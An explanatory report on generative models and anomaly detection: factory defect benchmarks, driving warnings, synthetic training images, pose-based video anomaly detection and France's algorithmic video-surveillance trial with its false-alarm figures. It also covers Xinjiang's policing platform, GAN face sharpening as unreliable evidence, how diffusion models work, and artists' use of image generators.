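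In *SuperADD*, Roming and colleagues worked at higher resolution and measured how well their detector outlines the defects in MVTec AD 2. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that are flagged. Their detector scored 57.42% under the lighting used in training and 54.35% under mixed lighting, compared with 3.7% and 3.4% for the original PatchCore. So detectors are improving quickly on the harder benchmark, but unevenly. On cans, *SuperADD* scored only 11.59% under familiar lighting and 0.38% under mixed lighting. It also tended to miss absent parts, such as the contents of an empty vial, much as the medical GAN accepted black X-rays. Nothing in such a picture looks strange by itself, so a detector can flag it only if it has learned what should be there.

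*Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports that replacing the plain backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures lowered the performance of popular detectors by 1.7 to 16 percentage points.

*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the car-parts maker Valeo and at Intel, describes a test closer to real production. It used VAD, a set of 5,000 photographs of one product with more than 20 kinds of real defect. As well as AUROC, the researchers measured how many good parts a detector passes if it is allowed to miss 2% of the bad ones. The rest of the good parts need a human check.

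| Detector | What it scores | Density? | AUROC on VAD | Good parts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | Distance to the nearest normal features | No | 88.0% | 16.5% |
| RD4AD | Error in reconstructing features | No | 84.7% | 20.1% |
| MSFlow | Likelihood of features under a flow | Yes | 84.4% | 26.6% |
| CS-Flow | Likelihood of features under a flow | Yes | 82.2% | 17.1% |
| GLASS | Resemblance to synthetic defects | No | 79.2% | 10.3% |
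| DRAEM | Resemblance to synthetic defects | No | 57.7% | 1.8% |

PatchCore has an AUROC of 88%, but a factory using it at this setting would still have to inspect more than 80% of its good parts by hand. All eight detectors in the comparison passed fewer than 28% of the good parts. MSFlow has a lower AUROC than PatchCore but would save more work, so a factory that chooses by AUROC alone can pick the wrong detector.

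The two flows are the clearest examples of density estimation in this field. They estimate the density of features from a pretrained network, which avoids much of the smoothness problem that affects densities of raw pixels. On a set of metal parts, CS-Flow had the highest AUROC of all eight detectors, at 96.8%, though both flows were usually poor at outlining defects. Older generative detectors did much worse. *Noise & pattern* (2025) compares detectors on the carpets in MVTec AD, where an early GAN-based detector scored 49% and a VAE 78%, against 98.2% for PatchCore and 100% for MSFlow.

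Human inspectors miss up to 25% of some types of defect, according to research that Baitieva and colleagues cite, so an imperfect detector could still help. But these experiments did not compare detectors with inspectors on the same production line, or count how many faulty parts reached customers. The benchmark scores are therefore much weaker evidence of a benefit in practice than they appear.

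### Driving and other AI systems

Detectors also react to changes unrelated to defects. When Baitieva and colleagues added blur, shadows and other disturbances to photographs from three datasets, PatchCore's average AUROC fell from 91.6% to 74.4%. This sensitivity is a nuisance in a factory, but they suggest using it to warn that a camera's images have changed. Other AI systems need similar warnings because a network can make wrong predictions with high confidence about things missing from its training data.

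In a car, the main network might label each object ahead as a vehicle, a pedestrian or part of the road. A second program takes the features of the current camera frame and scores how unusual they are compared with features from the training images, using a distance, a density or the output of a classifier. If the score crosses a threshold, the car treats the main network's labels as unreliable, but the score doesn't identify the object.

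The right response to an anomaly depends on how long the system can wait. A program that outlines livers can abstain and leave the scan to a radiologist, which takes some time. A moving car can't wait that long, but it can slow down and keep a larger distance while it collects more frames. It can also hand control to the driver, if the driver is alert and the warning comes early. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 120 metres in the four seconds a driver might need to take over.

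False alarms limit all these responses. Suppose the car checks ten frames a second, using the common threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. It would raise a false alarm about once every two seconds, and drivers would soon ignore the alarm or switch it off. Developers can set a stricter threshold or wait until several frames in a row look strange, but then the car will miss some real hazards or react to them later.

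The benchmark results leave little room for a stricter threshold. Even at the 95% setting, Hofmann and colleagues' classifier missed more than a third of foreign images when its normal set covered 1,000 classes. The test used stored photographs, so it can't show whether a warning would come early enough on the road. Establishing a safety benefit would require comparing crashes or near misses in similar cars with and without the detector, which benchmark research does not do.

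### Generated defects and rare scenes

Generators can also help detectors by producing examples of things that cameras rarely capture. Here the generator is used to sample new images rather than to score existing ones. The detector trained on these examples is often an ordinary classifier or a segmentation network, which labels each pixel as normal or defective.

*FAST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to add defects to photographs of normal products. The model takes a photograph, a mask that marks where the defect should go, and a short text naming the product and the type of damage. At each denoising step, it keeps the original photograph outside the mask, with noise added to match that step. A second network redraws the defect inside the mask at every step so that denoising does not smooth it away. The mask also serves as the label, so nobody has to outline each defect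 by hand.

*FAST* generated 500 images for each type of defect and trained segmentation networks on some of them. It scored the networks by intersection over union, the area the predicted and true defects share divided by the total area they cover together. If a network marks 80 pixels, the defect covers 100, and 72 overlap, the score is 72/108, or 67%. On MVTec AD, one segmentation network averaged 76.72% with defects from *FAST* and 67.71% with defects from the best earlier generator. When *FAST* generated defects without its second network, the average fell to 65.33%.

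Standard diffusion sampling with 1,000 steps produced the most realistic images, but the faster method needed only 50 steps to produce images that were better for training the segmentation network. With ten steps, the faster method reached 74.54%.

There are two reasons for caution. Xu and colleagues describe training on about a third of the generated images and keeping the rest for evaluation, so the scores may partly reflect how well the network recognises the defects this generator produces. The generator also learns from known types of defect, so its images may not prepare a detector for new ones. In the VAD results, the detectors that relied on synthetic defects did worst, although they used simpler methods than *FAST*. Even with 1,000 photographs of real defective parts to train on, the better of two supervised detectors reached only 89.0%, one point above PatchCore.

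The rare scenes in driving are often ordinary roads in bad weather. Researchers have used a GAN to add fog, snow and rain to clear-weather photographs, and a later study with the same lead author improved a car's object detector by training it further on bad-weather images from the commercial generator Midjourney. *Generative AI methods for synthesis of image data to train AI*, by Fokkinga, Eker and colleagues, cites both projects as precedents for military use. Most of the team work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and their review looks for ways to train systems that detect military objects and classify threats. These systems recognise known targets rather than anomalies, but they have the same shortage of examples.

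The review covers three techniques with close civilian counterparts: generating a whole scene, inserting an object into an existing photograph, and altering an image by changing its weather or converting it from visible light to infrared. Medical researchers have inserted synthetic tumours into scans to train programs that outline tumours. The same technique can add an armoured vehicle to a drone photograph.

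The same principles therefore apply in defence, but the models usually need more training. General image generators are trained on few images of military vehicles. When Fokkinga and colleagues used an unmodified model to insert a military vehicle into a photograph, the result did not keep all the vehicle's features. They got promising pictures by fine-tuning FLUX.1-dev, a generator with downloadable weights, on their own photographs of military vehicles. Users cannot fine-tune Midjourney directly, which makes it less suitable. A military developer thus needs a model it can modify and a fairly small set of its own images, and civilian research supplies most of the rest.

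Some of the military and naval studies in the review report better detection or classification after training on generated images. It is still unknown whether this helps in operations, a question Fokkinga and colleagues leave to future research. They also warn that invented details in the images could make the trained systems worse.

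## Anomaly detection applied to people on camera

Security cameras record far more video than people can watch. The French railway company SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen operators to monitor them, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of a French trial of video analysis software. One proposed remedy is video anomaly detection, in which software checks every stream and flags footage that differs from what the camera normally records, so that operators only need to watch the flagged footage.

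The French software, by contrast, recognised only the short list of events its developers had trained it to detect, such as somebody entering a forbidden zone, and ignored everything else, however strange. Only a detector that looks for departures from the normal needs a model of what is normal, so how much surveillance could gain from better generative models depends partly on which type of detector it uses.

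### From video frames to an alert

Hirschorn and Avidan (2022), in *Normalizing Flows for Human Pose Anomaly Detection*, built a detector that scores people by how they move and ignores what they look like:

1. One network finds each person in each frame and marks the positions of joints such as shoulders, elbows and knees.
2. A tracker links each person's skeleton from frame to frame.
3. The system cuts each track into overlapping windows of 24 frames, about a second of video, and rescales the positions so that a person's size and place in the picture matter less.
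4. A normalizing flow computes the density of each window.
5. Each frame gets the lowest log density of anybody in it. If that falls below a threshold, the system flags the frame for an operator.

The flow turns a window of joint positions x into a point of random noise centred on a known value μ. The log density is

log p(x) = C − ½‖f(x) − μ‖² + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

where C is a constant and the last term corrects for stretching. Suppose the noise had only two coordinates and μ were (3, 3). Leaving the last term aside, a walker who lands at (3.2, 2.9) scores 0.025 below the maximum, and a runner who lands at (5, 1) scores 4 below it.

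Every step of the flow has to be reversible, so developers leave half of the numbers unchanged and use them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. If the scale is 0.5 and the shift is 1, a 4 becomes 4 × 0.5 + 1 = 3. To reverse the step, a computer recomputes the scale and shift from the unchanged half, subtracts 1 and divides by 0.5. The contribution to the stretching term is the logarithm of the scale, here −0.69.

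Flows trained on pixels respond mostly to smoothness. Skeletons have no texture, and Hirschorn and Avidan argue that this is why density works better on skeletons. Their flow has about 1,000 parameters, against 83 million in the networks that find and track the skeletons. Nearly all of the system's parameters therefore come from ordinary research on recognising people, and a better image generator would do little to improve it.

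They also argue that skeletons protect privacy and prevent discrimination by appearance. Skin colour and clothing don't affect the score, but the camera still records faces, and the first network needs the original video. Movement isn't a neutral measure either, because people with a limp or an artificial leg may routinely walk in ways that a detector scores as anomalous. *Motion Semantics Guided Normalizing Flow for Privacy-Preserving Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a newer detector that models the broad action first and then scores finer deviations from it, such as walking with unusual joint angles or an unusual gait.

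### What the benchmarks call abnormal

Hirschorn and Avidan tested their detector on ShanghaiTech Campus, a collection of videos from 13 cameras around a Chinese university. The 330 training videos show only normal events. The 107 test videos also show abnormal events, which include fighting but also running, skating and cycling. The detector reached an AUROC of 85.9%, compared with 76.1% for the best earlier method based on poses and 84.2% for the best one based on appearance.

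The AUROC is calculated over individual frames, so a cyclist who takes ten seconds to cross the picture counts for more than a punch that takes one. A high score shows that the detector can tell walking from other movement, but doesn't show that it can find danger. The detector missed people dragging objects because their skeletons looked like those of ordinary walkers. Skaters could look like distant people walking towards the camera. A badly extracted skeleton could also look abnormal, and some older benchmark videos were too blurry for the method to work.

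Hirschorn and Avidan also trained one version of the detector on the test videos without labelling the abnormal parts. It still reached 83.8%, because normal movements were more common. An operator could apparently train on whatever a camera records. Another version, trained only on computer-animated people, reached 84.0% on the real campus footage, so developers may not need to film anybody.

UCF-Crime, the other standard benchmark, covers events closer to what police look for. Sultani, Chen and Shah introduced it in *Real-World Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2018). Its 1,900 videos total 128 hours and include 13 kinds of anomaly: abuse, arrest, arson, assault, burglary, explosions, fighting, road accidents, robbery, shooting, shoplifting, stealing and vandalism.

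Their detector learned from videos of these events as well as from normal ones. They labelled each training video only as containing an anomaly or not, divided it into 32 segments, and trained a network to score the top segment of an abnormal video higher than the top segment of a normal one. The detector reached an AUROC of 75.4%. A detector trained this way learns from examples of what it is supposed to find, so it is closer to a crime recogniser than to a model of normal life, though researchers call both anomaly detection.

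### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a system checks a million clips a day, ten of which show a real incident. If it catches 90% of incidents and has a false alarm rate of 1%, it will raise 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 1,100 is real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would still leave about 100 false alerts for the 9 true ones.

In general, the share of alerts that are real is

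c × r / (c × r + a × (1 − r))

where r is the share of clips that show an incident, c is the share of incidents that the system catches and a is the false alarm rate. With r at one in 100,000, even a perfect c barely helps. For half of the alerts to be real, a would have to be about 0.0009%, or one error in 111,000 normal clips.

Just 116 cameras produce about a million ten-second clips a day, since each camera produces 8,640. If an operator spends 30 seconds on each alert, checking them all takes about 83 hours a day at a 1% false alarm rate and 55 minutes at 0.01%. The lower rate would make the system usable, though more than nine alerts in ten would still be false.

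Crowds make false alarms more common for a detector that scores each frame by its most unusual person. If each person had an independent 1% chance of falling below the threshold by mistake, a frame with 50 people would raise a false alarm about 40% of the time.

The calculation overstates the problem of false alerts in one respect, because they come in runs. A puddle that looks like a suitcase may trigger an alert in every clip until it dries, and software can suppress the repeats. Operators can also look for events that are much more common than crimes. People wander into forbidden parts of a railway station every day, so a system that looks for them can produce mostly correct alerts, though those alerts may not be worth having.

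### Eight listed events

France tried this at some scale around the 2024 Olympics. Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), in *Rapport d'information*, their report to the French Senate, describe the legal basis. A law of 19 May 2023 allowed police, fire services and transport security staff to run algorithms on camera images in real time, at sporting, recreational and cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. A decree then listed the eight events that the software could look for:

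- abandoned objects
- weapons
- a person or vehicle moving in the wrong direction
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden zone
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- excessive crowd density
- fires.

The law banned face recognition, all other biometric processing, and any link with other files of personal data. An alert alone could not justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use, for a month at a time.

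The software detected predefined events rather than statistical outliers, so unusual behaviour that matched none of them, such as a handstand in a station, would have raised no alert. Suppliers trained it on short labelled clips, so it learned to detect falls from many examples of them. The interior ministry ruled out systems that keep learning from the cameras they monitor. Staff then outlined the zones to watch in each camera's picture and chose the thresholds, such as more than ten people at a density above five per square metre.

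The four participants were the Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes. They used about 800 cameras in around 70 places, at a total cost of about €0.9 million. Cannes used software from Videtics, and the others used software from Wintics.

### What the alerts were worth

The operators kept their own counts over different periods, and the Comité d'évaluation warns that settings and camera positions affected these counts. The table gives the main figures.

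| Operator and period | Event | Alerts | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Forbidden zone | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| SNCF, 56 days over six events | Forbidden zone | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| SNCF, 56 days over six events | Abandoned object | 629 | 423 | 67% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 42 | 10% |
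| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong direction | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Cannes, film festival | All events | 37,194 | No count | – |

The software was fairly good at finding people in forbidden zones and dense crowds, and poor at finding abandoned objects. But correct alerts were often useless. For example, a maintenance worker on the tracks counts as a true detection. RATP sent 14 of its 2,085 Olympic alerts, about one in 149, to its command post. The Paris police judged 55 of their detections during the Paralympics useful enough to prompt action by the control room.

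SNCF classed 168 of its 270 Olympic alerts for abandoned objects as false, including 94 caused by station furniture and 35 by things like puddles, reflections and light. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning equipment, which left 21 that SNCF considered relevant. The committee also reports that more than 80% of all SNCF's Olympic alerts were true, but by its other counts at least 22% were false.

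The software wrongly classed people who were sitting or standing still, notably homeless people, as abandoned objects. The Paris police gave up on detecting falls after the set-up phase because the software confused people with objects of similar size. In Cannes, it classed a pavement as a person on the ground. Car headlights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset set off false fire alerts.

Cannes had the most trouble with the number of alarms. It never used more than 17 cameras, yet they produced 37,194 alarms during the film festival. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene. Outstretched arms and a person scratching their nose triggered weapon alerts. By the Christmas market, the city had chosen lower cameras and better settings, and the software detected the guns of soldiers on patrol. The only alert that sent officers to the scene was for a blunt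 katana somebody had won at the funfair.

Elsewhere, the Paris police intervened once because of an alert, and SNCF intervened seven times. Over the whole trial, RATP passed 62 cases to its command post for further checks, and staff intervened in a few of them.

These figures leave out the incidents that the software missed. Counting those would have meant watching all the video or staging events in front of the cameras, and the operators rarely did either. The committee had wanted staff to leave bags or walk into forbidden zones as a test. Without such tests, nobody can work out the share of incidents caught, which is c in the formula for rare events.

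### Why the operators want to keep it

A few interventions for €0.9 million is a poor return, but the Olympics were an unusually hard setting to show a benefit in. Police officers were almost everywhere and often saw a problem before an alert could help. The Comité d'évaluation found the software more useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, a rowing venue with a large closed area that patrols could not cover all the time. There, police could send a drone to check an alert and then a patrol on bicycles. RATP halved the time it took to respond once it had an alert.

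There is also a real need for such software. About 14,000 times a year, SNCF has to cordon off the area around an abandoned object, and people on railway tracks are in danger whether or not they mean any harm. Finding them doesn't require a name, a face or a theory about how suspicious people behave. The committee concluded that the trial, as designed and run, did not infringe civil liberties. Nearly all the RATP and SNCF staff it met wanted to keep the software. The Paris police were less sure, and one officer described it as perhaps the future but not the present.

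Dumont and de La Gontrie judged the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system permanently or dropping it. They recommended a longer trial with stronger safeguards. Their reading of the numbers is fair, but a longer trial will do little to settle the question unless someone measures the incidents the system misses.

Opponents worry more about later uses of automated video analysis than about its use to detect abandoned suitcases. In *Amendement n°CL513*, the deputies K/Bidi and Faucillon (2026) argue that automated analysis changes the nature of a camera and threatens privacy and freedom of movement, and that no public scientific evidence shows that it works. In 2022, France's data protection authority, CNIL, had already called the detection of suspicious behaviour a change of both degree and nature.

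The staff's suggestions give this worry some support. One RATP employee wanted to find unlicensed street vendors. RATP asked for a way to detect fights and to follow individuals without biometrics. Some Paris officers thought the software might help when a protest march suddenly changes direction. Each suggestion would use the same cameras with a longer list of events to detect.

Some users have run video analysis without legal authorisation. The Comité d'évaluation had indications that local authorities were still running it outside the law. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled in *Nice* that the city of Nice could not use algorithms to analyse images from cameras at school entrances, because no law authorised it. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that campaigns against video analysis, reports in its summary *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that shops still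 widely use Veesion's software to look for shoplifting gestures, despite findings that it is illegal.

### From the Olympics to 2030

The trial's legal authority expired on 31 March 2025. Parliament had tried to extend it through a bill on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension that April because it was unrelated to the bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) recounts in a later submission to the council. A law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Olympics revived the trial until the end of 2027.

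Within months the government sought another extension, in a public order bill known as RIPOST. A parliamentary committee removed the extension in June by adopting an amendment from K/Bidi and Faucillon, and the government restored it in July. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral, 2e séance du mardi 21 juillet 2026* (2026) records the final debate, in which the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called algorithmic video analysis an indispensable tool that needed more time and a wider scope. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August, as reported in RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026).

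The law extends the trial to 2030 and widens it beyond large events. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n°907* (2026), which deputies passed in July, adds political events such as summits. It also adds buildings and places open to the public that face a serious risk, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister draws up the list of these places, which could include tourist sites.

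Under that wording, permission for a place at permanent risk lasts as long as the permit for the cameras themselves. La Quadrature du Net describes the adopted law as allowing three months at a time, renewable for as long as the threat persists, and expects near-permanent use in practice. The purpose is still limited to preventing terrorism and serious harm, and the software may still look only for predetermined events. (European Union rules on biometric surveillance apply separately.)

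The government argues that with the wider scope it will learn more from varied and frequent use than it did from a few concerts. This argument has some merit, since every operator got better results with longer use and more careful settings. But the trial began as a measure for one summer, and by 2030 it will have been in law for seven years, still called an experiment.

### Asking for an event in words

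The French suppliers had to train their software separately for each kind of event. Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text about them, make most of that training unnecessary. An operator can describe an event in a sentence and use the model to check whether a clip shows it.

In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Training-free Video Anomaly Detection* (2024), Zanella, Menapace and colleagues used one model to caption video frames and a language model to summarise the captions over a short period and rate how anomalous the scene was, from 0 to 1. With no training on surveillance video, the system reached an AUROC of 80.3% on UCF-Crime, higher than the 75.4% that Sultani and colleagues got by training on videos of the crimes. Models have improved a great deal since then.

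The Comité d'évaluation expects such systems to perform very well and to be hard to regulate, and suggests that the technical limits in the French tender may have put off suppliers with more advanced products. The new approach could correct some of the trial's errors, because a model that can describe a scene is less likely to mistake a cleaning trolley for an abandoned suitcase. It could also remove a technical barrier to going beyond the list of permitted events. When each event required thousands of labelled clips, adding "people handing out leaflets" meant commissioning new software. With a vision-language model it could mean typing that phrase, so only the law, access controls and log checks would limit what the system detects.

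These generative models produce text. They use general knowledge of what scenes usually contain, without computing the probability density of an image. Surveillance can therefore benefit from generative AI while using almost nothing from image generators.

### Xinjiang's policing platform

In Xinjiang, China, police treated unusual behaviour as suspicious in itself. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and official records, and flagged people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch obtained the officers' app and examined its code for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door and not socialising with neighbours.

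According to classified documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in *China Cables* (2019), the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the internment camps, and detained another 706 on criminal grounds.

The technology was less impressive than its reputation suggested. Human Rights Watch found that much of it seemed to consist of simple conditional rules. For example, the system prompted officers to investigate anyone driving a car registered to another person. Cameras were only one source of data. Nothing in the published code suggests that the system had learned a probability distribution of normal behavior.

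False alarms also had different consequences in Xinjiang. A railway company that investigates too many suitcases wastes its own time, so it has a reason to raise the alarm threshold. Police in Xinjiang had less reason to do so, because the people they detained suffered for their mistakes. A bad detector of rare events raises mostly false alarms, which makes it impractical in a control room but did little to restrain the police. Making the detector more or less accurate would not have solved this problem.

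### What patents can show

Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues examined the link between academic research and surveillance in *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Nature, 2025). They collected more than 19,000 papers in computer vision, the field that gets computers to interpret images, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. In a sample that they coded by hand, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. The number of papers linked to surveillance-enabling patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

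This is good evidence that extracting information about people is ordinary work in the field, not limited to a few companies. It is weaker evidence about any particular camera, because a patent's owner may never build the invention. A citation also doesn't prove that the inventor needed the paper, since lawyers and patent examiners add citations too. And "data about humans" includes much more than surveillance data, such as measurements of a stroke patient's walk.

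The study covers all of computer vision, most of which concerns recognising things in images. It therefore supports a link between surveillance and research on finding and tracking people, but does not show that image generators contribute much. Motorola Solutions, which sells video security systems, paid for part of Hirschorn and Avidan's work on the pose detector, a more direct link to surveillance than a citation.

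### Faces that the camera did not record

Image generators enter surveillance when someone uses one to sharpen a blurred picture that serves as evidence. Suppose a camera records one pixel with a brightness of 100 where a sharper camera would have recorded four. The four might all have been 100, or they might have been 20, 180, 180 and 20. Both sets average 100, so the recorded pixel would be the same in either case. The generator fills in the missing detail by sampling from what was common in its training images.

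*PULSE* (2020), by Menon, Damian and colleagues, describes a program that searches the faces the GAN StyleGAN can produce for one that, when shrunk, matches a blurred picture. It could turn a face of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 1,024 by 1,024, replacing each original pixel with 4,096 new ones. The results looked like sharp photographs. When somebody gave the program a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man, which was a valid answer because it matched the pixelated picture when shrunk.

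When a GAN sharpens a blurred face, the features most likely to disappear are uncommon ones, such as a scar, which are also the most useful for identifying somebody. There is no sharp original to show what the GAN replaced, whereas a radiologist can check the original scan when a GAN replaces a tumour with ordinary tissue. If police then run the generated face through a face recognition system, they may get a high-confidence match with someone who was not there.

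Some kinds of enhancement, such as brightening a dark image, do not invent detail. Software can also combine several frames of a moving car to make its number plate readable, because each frame samples the plate at slightly different points and so adds real information. Courts have difficulty because invented detail can look just as convincing as real detail. In 2024, a judge in Washington state refused to let the defence in a murder trial show jurors a phone video that it had enhanced with AI software. The enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, and the judge found that forensic video experts had not accepted the method as reliable.

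## How image generators make pictures, and what artists gain

Illustrators want image generators to invent detail, although invented detail makes a sharpened image of a face worthless as evidence. Many generators produce this detail by diffusion, which removes noise step by step.

### Learning to recognise noise

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that diffusion could produce high-quality images. They scale each colour value to lie between −1 and 1 and define 1,000 levels of noise. A picture at level t is

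x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x₀ is the original picture and ε is noise, drawn separately from a bell curve for every colour value. The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the first level to nearly 0 at the last, so the picture fades out as the noise fades in. On their schedule, the picture keeps about 95% of its strength at level 100, 28% at level 500 and 0.6% at level 1,000.

In training, a computer picks a random picture, a random level and fresh noise, mixes them, and gives the network the mixture and the level. The network has to guess the noise. The training objective is

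L(θ) = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² ]

Here θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers, and ε_θ(x_t, t) is its estimate of the noise in x_t. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences between the true and estimated noise over every colour value. E is the average over random choices of t, x₀ and ε. Training adjusts θ to make this average as small as possible.

If a colour value is 0.5 at level 500 and the noise draw is 1.2, the network receives 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 1.2, or about 1.29. If it predicts noise of 1.1, the squared error is 0.01. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean picture, because either one can be calculated from the other. But a noise prediction of 1.1 implies a clean value of about 0.84 instead of 0.5, so when the noise is heavy, a small error in the predicted noise becomes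 a large error in the picture.

Ho and colleagues also tried an objective that weights the noise levels so that the total gives a bound on −log p(x). On CIFAR-10 images, it gave a slightly better density than the unweighted objective, with a bound of 3.70 bits per dimension against 3.75. The unweighted objective made much better pictures, scoring 3.17 against 13.51 on a measure of image quality where lower is better. Most of the information measured by the density describes details too fine for people to see, and the unweighted objective puts less emphasis on the faint noise that hides them. Developers therefore train the same kind of model differently depending on whether they want good pictures or good densities.

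### From static to picture

To make a new picture, a computer fills the frame with pure noise and works down from level 1,000, applying

x_{t−1} = [x_t − β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)] / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t z

At each level, the computer uses the network to estimate the noise, subtracts a small fraction of that estimate, rescales the result and, except at the final step, adds a little fresh noise z of strength σ_t. The number β_t sets the step size and rises from 0.0001 at the first level to 0.02 at the last. At level 500, the computer subtracts about 1% of the estimated noise and adds fresh noise with a strength of about 0.1.

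The network removes noise in small steps because a huge number of different pictures could lie behind heavy noise, and its best estimate in one big step would be a blurred average of them. Small steps settle the picture gradually, starting with the layout and ending with edges and textures. The random noise determines which picture emerges, so different starting noise leads to a different picture.

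Running the network 1,000 times on a full-size picture takes a lot of computation. Later sampling methods need a few dozen steps or fewer. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, reduced the computation in each step by running the diffusion model on a compressed code instead of on pixels. The first version of Stable Diffusion represented a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432. Once the noise has been removed from the code, a decoder turns it into pixels.

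### How a prompt steers the result

Developers of text-to-image models train them on pictures with captions. A text encoder turns the caption into lists of numbers, roughly one list per word, and the network also uses them to predict the noise. If the caption mentions a bear, a brown smudge in the static is more likely to be fur than soil.

Cross-attention links the words of the prompt to particular parts of the picture. At each location, the network weights each word by its relevance and takes in more information from the words with higher weights. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) maps these weights for a picture of a bear and a bird, showing where each word has its effect.

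Most generators then exaggerate the prompt's influence. The network makes two guesses at every step, one with the prompt and one without, and the computer combines them:

ε̂ = ε_without + w × (ε_with − ε_without)

If the guesses for one value are 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, a setting of w = 7.5, common in early Stable Diffusion, gives 0.95. Ho and Salimans (2022), who introduced this method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found that stronger guidance improves individual images but makes them less varied. Pictures from popular generators therefore tend to exaggerate what the prompt describes and are not unbiased samples from the distribution the network learned. Users usually prefer the exaggerated pictures.

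### Editing a picture and teaching a model a subject

To edit an existing picture, software can add a moderate amount of noise and then denoise the result with a new prompt. The noise destroys the detail but leaves the rough arrangement of light and colour. In inpainting, the user marks an area and the software regenerates only that part. *FAST* used the same principle to add defects to photographs of factory products.

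*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* presents a way to edit a picture by changing its prompt. The method generates the picture again with one word changed but reuses the attention maps from the first run, so the layout stays much the same. *Synthetic Image Generation in Cyber Influence Operations* (Mathys, Willi and colleagues, 2024) describes another tool, ControlNet, which makes the generated picture follow a sketch or the outlines of a photograph.

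A general model has no information about one illustrator's invented character or somebody's dog. DreamBooth, a method that Mathys and colleagues used, can add such a subject to the model with as few as three to five pictures. The user links the pictures to a rare made-up word and continues training the model with the usual objective. A prompt containing that word can then produce a picture of the dog on the moon. The user can add a style in the same way.

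An image generator can be trained on new pictures without changing the whole model. Low-rank adaptation keeps the original weights fixed and trains a correction to them, which is the product of two thin tables of numbers. For a weight table of 1,000 by 1,000, tables of 1,000 by 4 and 4 by 1,000 hold 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. The resulting file is small enough to share easily. The method includes no check that the person in the pictures, or the artist who made them, agreed to this use.

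### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The generators of 2022 produced striking pictures but followed instructions poorly. They turned lettering into nonsense and often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. If a prompt named two animals, Stable Diffusion might draw only one. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) addressed this by adjusting the noisy code during sampling until every subject in the prompt had a strong effect somewhere in the picture.

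In 2024, Mathys and colleagues found that open models excelled at illustrations, but that convincing photographs still took a lot of human work. They picked their best pictures of military vehicles from batches of 16, and even those had irregular tyres.

The leading generators of 2026 can lay out a poster with readable text, follow long and detailed prompts, and revise a picture over a conversation while leaving most of it unchanged. Google's Nano Banana Pro, released in late 2025, could already combine up to 14 pictures and keep up to five people recognisable. OpenAI's Images 2.0 runs a reasoning step before drawing, according to The Next Web. These advances mean users need less technical skill. Attaching a reference picture, for example, often achieves what required training with DreamBooth in 2022.

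### Artists and their machines

Artists used computers to make pictures long before today's image generators. The painter Harold Cohen began work on the program AARON in the early 1970s and continued for decades. AARON followed rules Cohen wrote, such as how to close a shape or how the parts of a body fit together, and did not learn from other people's pictures. Cohen coloured many of the drawings by hand.

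With GANs, choosing the training pictures became part of making the art. Anna Ridler photographed and labelled about 10,000 tulips, then used them to train a GAN for *Mosaic Virus*, in which the price of bitcoin controls the stripes on generated tulips. The French group Obvious trained a GAN on existing portraits, and in 2018 Christie's sold the resulting print, *Edmond de Belamy*, for $432,500. Part of the code came from another artist, Robbie Barrat, so the sale started an argument about who deserved the credit.

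Artists have recently made work by adapting image models and by writing prompts. For the 2024 Whitney Biennial in New York, Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst adapted a text-to-image model to pictures of Herndon in a costume with exaggerated red hair. Visitors to the museum's website could generate their own versions of the character. Jason Allen reported using at least 624 prompts to make the picture that won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The US Copyright Office still refused to register it, because Allen would not exclude the generated parts from the claim.

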